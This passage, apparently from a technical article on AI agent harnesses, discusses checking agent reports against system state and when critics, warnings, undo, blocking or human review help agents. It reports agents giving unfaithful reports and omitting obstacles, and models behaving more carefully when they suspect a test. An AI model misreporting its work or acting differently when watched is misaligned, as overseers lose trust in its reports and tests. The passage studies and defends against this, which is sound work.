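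In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, instructions did little when a tool returned partial data that looked normal. They may work better here because the agent has already detected the missing file and only has to report it.

Test results may also understate the problem. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and expects such tests to become more misleading. If a model reports obstacles more carefully when it suspects a test, it will omit more of them in daily use than in tests.

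### Comparing the claim with the state

A better check starts from what must be true for the claim to hold. In the pull request case, "done" meant that the pull request contained the new code, so the harness could have fetched the latest commit on that pull request from the server. More tests of the code would have missed the error. For "deployed and healthy", the harness has to check which version is running as well as whether the service responds.

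Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which makes part of this comparison automatically. It uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims and look for evidence of each one in the agent's log. FaithDetector found 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, while the same model found 60% when they just asked it to find any. It also flagged 2.2% of the accurate claims. If those false alarms are independent, a report with six claims, all accurate, has about a 13% chance of being flagged. FaithDetector can't query the live system, so it can miss a failure that left no trace in the log.

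A postcondition on the payment record can show whether the refund agent sent the $34. But the harness should take its list of checks from the customer's request, not from the agent's report. If the customer also asked for a return label and the agent forgot it, the report could be entirely true even though the label is missing.

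## When does acting on a warning help?

An agent that receives a correct warning may fix the problem, ignore the warning or abandon work that was going well. Besides warning the agent, the harness can undo the last step, hold back a call or ask a person. A detector's accuracy doesn't determine which of these actions will help, if any.

### Adding up gains and losses

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, compare the same tasks with and without interventions. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent fails on its own, *r* the share of those failures that interventions rescue, and *d* the share of its successes that they spoil. The success rate then changes by

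*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*.

The reasoning is the same as in the break-even formula for self-correction, and interventions help only if

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*).

In a pilot on 50 household tasks from ALFWorld, an agent based on Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time. Interventions turned about 12% of its failures into successes, but also turned about 56% of its successes into failures. At those rates, intervening helps only if the agent fails more than 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or about 82%, of the time. The agent's failure rate was above that threshold, and the calculated gain in its success rate is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045, or about 4.5 percentage points.

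Now suppose the shop's agent fails only 30% of the time, with the same *r* and *d*. Its success rate would change by 0.3 × 0.12 − 0.7 × 0.56 = −0.356, falling from 70% to about 34%.

Interventions help overall when they rescue more tasks than they spoil. In the pilot, they spoiled successes at nearly five times the rate at which they rescued failures, but the agent still gained because it had about eight times as many failures as successes. Vasudev and colleagues write in places that a gain requires *d*/*r* to be below 1, but that is true only if *d* and *r* are numbers of tasks rather than rates.

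The measured gain in the pilot was 4.7 points. The values of *r* and *d* apparently came from the same runs, in which case the formula must reproduce that gain apart from rounding, so the match doesn't show that it can predict anything. A better test is whether rates from a pilot stay about the same in a larger run.

### An accurate critic that lowered success

The main experiment used a critic with 0.6 billion parameters, trained to predict from the steps so far whether a run would fail. It had an AUROC of 0.94 on unseen tasks from the GAIA and HotPotQA benchmarks. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The warning contained only a statement that the critic "predicts this action may lead to task failure" and a request to reconsider.

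Vasudev and colleagues tested each intervention with the critic's raw probabilities and with recalibrated ones, which makes four versions. The table shows success rates without the critic and with the best of the four versions.

| Agent's model | HotPotQA: alone | HotPotQA: best version | GAIA: alone | GAIA: best version | ALFWorld: alone | ALFWorld: best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 18.9% | 14.5% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
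| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 34.4% | 31.1% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 46.7% | 16.7% | 16.1% | 16.6% |

MiniMax lost about 26 points on HotPotQA even with the least harmful version. The only significant gain came from adding a warning, which helped Qwen by 2.8 points on ALFWorld (*p* = 0.014). That gain could partly be luck, because it is close to the smallest effect detectable with 202 tasks and was the best result of four versions.

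The pilot correctly indicated the direction of the effect in the full ALFWorld run but greatly overestimated its size. Qwen failed 94% of these 202 tasks. With the pilot's *r* and *d*, the formula predicts a gain of about 8 points, but the four versions gained only 1.1 to 2.8. One likely reason is that the pilot's 50 tasks, at an 11% success rate, contained only five or six successes, very few from which to estimate how many successes an intervention will spoil.

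A high failure rate doesn't guarantee that acting on a warning will help. Qwen failed 81% of GAIA tasks, and every version of the intervention made its results worse. The paper's counts of rescued and spoiled tasks don't explain this. For MiniMax, they include 61 rescued and 62 spoiled tasks across HotPotQA and GAIA, which would mean almost no change, but its success rate fell by 26 to 30 points. The success rates are therefore stronger evidence than the paper's explanation of them.

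### What went wrong in the spoiled runs?

In every spoiled run that Vasudev and colleagues analysed, the agent would have succeeded within its first two steps. In one run, the question was which star of the television series *Roseanne* appears in the film *Scream 2*. The agent had the answer, but the critic interrupted it. The agent then ran a search, which the critic also flagged, and ran out of steps without submitting an answer. On HotPotQA, the share of MiniMax's runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

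The critic's timing helped little. In one comparison on HotPotQA, Qwen scored 57% alone, 51% when the critic chose when to intervene, and 49% when the harness intervened equally often at random. Even a perfect critic, which interrupted only runs that were going to fail, would have raised the three models' scores by only 4.0 to 7.7 points, because most of those runs still failed after the intervention.

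Forbidding early interventions protects an agent that is often right straight away, but it can remove the benefit for one that usually fails. On HotPotQA, waiting until after the fifth step to intervene limited Qwen's loss to four points. On ALFWorld, late warnings left Qwen at 5.8%, the same as without a critic, and late undoing lowered it to 4.3%.

These results come from tests of older open models with a small critic and a vague warning. A larger critic, with 14 billion parameters, was no more accurate, but it was trained on the same limited data. Newer agents may cope better with an interruption. They also fail less often, so a warning can rescue fewer runs and may disrupt more that would have succeeded. Gandhi and colleagues' trained critics did raise success on SWE-bench Verified, but they advised agents that failed 78% to 97% of tasks without help.

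### Errors that agents fix by themselves

An intervention is wasted if the agent was about to correct the error anyway. Duan and colleagues built the ReInBench dataset to measure how often this happens. It contains 1,259 recorded runs on desktop and web tasks, with 1,403 errors. Two models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked every one. The agents resolved 725 of the errors (52%) without help.

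Agents that recovered from an error usually did so quickly. Half of the recoveries with a clear start and end took at most two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although the slowest took 78. A critic that reviews the run every five steps would therefore often comment on an error the agent has already fixed.

The share of errors that agents resolved varied widely between models. On desktop tasks, it was 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60.9% for Kimi K2.5 and 65.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two Claude models were just as far apart on tasks where all three models had made errors, so easier tasks don't explain the gap. On web tasks, an agent based on GPT-5 resolved only 32.8%, but the tasks, the agent's design and the recorded evidence were different, so this figure is weak evidence about GPT-5 itself. Because newer models tend to recover more often, a team that upgrades its agent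 should measure *r* and *d* again.

Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they fixed every error in the run, but only 18.0% when they fixed some and 20.6% when they fixed none. A critic can therefore help most with errors the agent would otherwise leave unfixed.

Duan and colleagues propose a method called ReCoF to pick these out at the moment an error occurs:

1. It takes the task and up to five recent steps, including screenshots, ending with the error.
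2. Several small classifiers, trained on past errors with known outcomes, each estimate the chance that the agent won't recover. Some use the text, some the screenshots and some both.
3. A language model reads the same steps and gives a verdict on whether the agent will recover.
4. A final formula combines the estimates, with weights that depend on the verdict.

In the last step, classifier *j* gets the weight *w*ⱼ + *v*ⱼ if the language model predicts that the error will persist and *w*ⱼ − *v*ⱼ if it predicts a recovery. Training can therefore give a classifier more weight when its prediction matches the language model's. The formula also adjusts for which model the agent runs on.

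ReCoF identified 59% to 75% of the errors that the agent never fixed, depending on the agent, while the language model alone identified 44% to 57%. When ReCoF predicted that an error would last, it was right about 70% of the time. The test used only 238 errors, and the researchers gave ReCoF the step where each one occurred, so a real harness would first need a detector to find that step. They also didn't intervene, so the results don't show whether help would remove the errors that ReCoF predicts will last.

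### Will the intervention work?

Two runs can be equally likely to fail and still need different responses. One may be salvageable by a stronger model, while in the other the agent has already broken something that nobody can repair. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, therefore base the decision on the difference

*Q*(intervene) − *Q*(continue),

where *Q* is the expected value of the final result after each choice, including costs. A failure score describes only the second term.

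To measure both terms, the researchers replayed ALFWorld runs up to a chosen point, then tried continuing, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. Among points with a failure score above 0.7, handing off was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. Recalibration makes the probabilities more accurate but doesn't separate these cases, because it leaves the runs in the same order.

They then trained a controller on the measured outcomes and tested it on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the stronger model.

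| When the harness hands off | Share of tasks handed off | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 40% |
| When failure looks likely | 48% | 37% |
| When the controller expects a handoff to pay off | 35% | 45% |

The controller solved more tasks with fewer handoffs. The base agents were old models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Part of the benefit may come from stopping at the right time. The advantage shrank to two or three points of average value on maths and factual questions, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its answer. That check rarely works, so timing it better can't help much.

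Even looking at the environment again can do harm. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) sometimes gave an agent an outdated description of the room it was in. They then continued each run twice from the same point, once normally and once after an extra "look" action that returned the current description. Over 106 tasks, when the description was outdated, the extra look turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. When the description was already correct, it turned 2 failures into successes and 6 successes into failures.

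In a test of 300 runs, a rule that learned from such pairs when to look again raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%. It rescued 11 runs that would have failed and lost 2 that would have succeeded. It never intervened when the description was correct. But a simpler rule that only looked for anomalies raised the success rate by 2.0 points, and the difference between the two rules could be due to chance.

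In a separate test with outdated descriptions, the extra look rescued ten runs. Eight of the ten still succeeded when Xiao and colleagues hid the new description from the agent. Just taking a different path can rescue a failing run, so a fair test of a warning should compare it with an interruption that contains no useful information.

### Does better feedback change the balance?

One objection to *The Intervention Paradox* is that its warning gave the agent no information it could act on. More specific feedback might raise *r*, lower *d*, or both.

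*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) tested this with agents that invent details the user never gave. For example, a user asks for a flight to Sydney without naming a date, and the agent books one for a date it chose itself. The critic, a small add-on to the agent's own model, processes each tool call as the agent writes it and then identifies any invented value. This adds less than 10 milliseconds per call. If the critic finds one, the harness blocks the call before it runs.

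The comparison used the same detector and changed only the message. The generic message said that the agent had hallucinated, and the specific one named the invented value. The figures cover 500 conversations with familiar kinds of tools.

| | No critic | Generic message | Specific message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 16.4% | 20.3% | 22.1% |
| Values sent to tools that were correct | 49.7% | 66.1% | 69.8% |
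| Required values that the agent supplied | 54.8% | 41.9% | 54.4% |
| Correct calls blocked | – | 9.4% | 2.9% |
| Recoveries after a block | – | 23.9% | 37.0% |

Both messages produced a net gain in completed tasks. The 1.8-point difference between them is within the margin of error, but the specific message clearly did less damage. Agents that received the generic message often kept guessing at other values, while those that received the specific one were more likely to ask the user for the missing detail. This probably also explains why fewer correct calls were blocked with the specific message, since the detector was the same.

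The test favoured intervention because the simulated user deliberately withheld details and the agent failed 84% of tasks without help. The models were also small. On unfamiliar tools, task completion stayed near 2% regardless of which message the agent received, and the harness blocked 13.2% of correct calls even with the specific message.

More detailed warnings don't help every agent. Vasudev and colleagues replaced their stock warning with an explanation that the agent's own model wrote for the situation. Qwen's score on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it scored on its own, and MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. An explanation that adds no new evidence may only make a mistaken warning more persuasive.

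A critic can get new evidence by inspecting the application. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, tested such a critic on AppWorld, ALFWorld and the simulated shop WebShop. The critic works in a read-only copy of the environment as it stood at a given step. If it finds a problem, the agent receives a critique and a corrected next action. The researchers compared this with three other kinds of advice: the agent's own reflection, an action chosen by a stronger model, and guidance from a list of mistakes the agent had made on other tasks. They tried each kind at every step but the last in each of 1,864 runs and let the agent finish each time, producing about 82,000 continuations.

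Every kind of advice lowered the average score of AppWorld runs that would have succeeded without it. Intervening once in every run, with guidance based on past mistakes, lowered the Qwen agent's average by 9.9 points on those runs. Li and colleagues therefore trained a monitor to predict how much advice would help at each step, and set its threshold to limit how many successful runs it would disturb. With this monitor, the Gemma agent's scores improved as follows, where "live" means that the advice came during the run and "afterwards" means that the harness returned to an earlier step once the run had ended.

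| Kind of advice | AppWorld: live | AppWorld: afterwards | ALFWorld: live | ALFWorld: afterwards | WebShop: live | WebShop: afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic that inspects the application | +0.2 | +2.2 | +2.7 | +5.6 | +4.2 | +5.1 |
| List of past mistakes | +4.6 | +4.5 | +8.1 | +10.7 | +5.8 | +5.5 |

The inspecting critic produced net gains, although its live gain on AppWorld was negligible. The list of past mistakes did better everywhere, perhaps because a general reminder also helps at later steps, whereas a corrected action fixes only the next step.

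Some of these gains would have come from a second try alone. When the researchers subtracted the effect of returning to the same step and continuing without a message, Gemma's gain on ALFWorld fell from 10.7 points to 5.0, and the Qwen agent's live gain of 1.1 points on AppWorld disappeared.

In runs that advice could rescue, advice helped most in the middle of the run, but the first step that a later review marked as wrong usually came in the last third. A system that locates the first error precisely may therefore still advise the agent too late.

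### Choosing a response

The right response depends on how reliable the warning is and on whether the action can be reversed. For the refund agent, the choices look like this:

| Response | Example | Best suited to | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Let the agent continue and check again before it pays | Lookups, plans and drafts | The error persists |
| Comment | Point out that the customer mentioned only the kettle | Reversible work, with specific evidence | The agent ignores the comment or drops a correct plan |
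| Undo | Restore the previous draft of the reply | Changes that the harness can fully restore | It discards good work |
| Block | Hold back the $86 request | Irreversible actions, before they run | It delays correct refunds |
| Restart | Begin again from the customer's message | Runs that have changed nothing outside | It repeats any payment already made |
| Choose among finished attempts | Draft three refund plans and carry out one | Work that can be finished as a draft or in a copy | It costs several runs, and the judge may choose badly |
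| Ask a person | Show an employee the message and the $86 | Irreversible, expensive or ambiguous actions | It takes time and money |

Waiting to act on a warning is a sensible default for reversible actions, because agents fix many errors within two or three steps. The exception is when one of those steps is a payment. The harness can let the agent revise its refund plan freely and still run a strict check just before the payment.

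Undoing steps or restarting a run works well in benchmarks because the experimenter can restore the environment. In Li and colleagues' ALFWorld tests, returning the agent to an earlier step chosen by a monitor, with no added message, raised Gemma's score by 4.6 points and Qwen's by 9.4. But a shop can't take back an email or a payment this way, and a run restarted after a payment must reuse the original idempotency key to avoid a duplicate payment.

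Choosing among finished attempts leaves each run undisturbed, so a false alarm can't disrupt a good one. On HotPotQA, always picking the better of two attempts would have raised scores by 6.7 to 11.0 points, more than perfectly timed interventions would have. When Vasudev and colleagues used their imperfect critic to choose, the overall score rose by 1.5 points for GLM and fell by 2.6 for Qwen. The attempts differed on only 11 tasks for GLM and 8 for Qwen.

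Bad advice can do harm even when the system keeps its best attempt. *The Critic Can Hurt* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a related problem, in which a language model suggests what to try next in an automated search for machine-learning models. The search always kept its best result so far. With an 8-billion-parameter model giving the advice, it still did worse than random search on 7 of 8 datasets, because it used its eight attempts on poor suggestions. Stronger models mostly did less harm.

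Blocking is the only automatic response in the table that can stop an irreversible action. It also works even if the agent ignores the warning, an advantage shown in SilentGuard's results. A false alarm does less harm if someone can release the blocked call, because a correct refund then arrives late instead of never. In the formula, a quick review lowers *d* by turning most spoiled successes into delays.

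None of these experiments tested handing the decision to a person, but some arithmetic shows when it should pay. Suppose a fraction *q* of flagged refunds are wrong, each wrong refund loses *L*, and a check costs *c* and always finds the error. Asking is worthwhile if

*qL* > *c*.

The check in the earlier example raised 135 flags, 40 of them correct, and missed 10 errors among the 865 steps it didn't flag. If every step were a refund and every error an overpayment of $52, human review would save an average of about $15 per flagged refund and $0.60 per unflagged one. If each review cost $3, including the cost of the delay, the shop should have an employee review only the flagged refunds. If the refunds were $5,000 each and the error rates were the same, an employee should review all of them.
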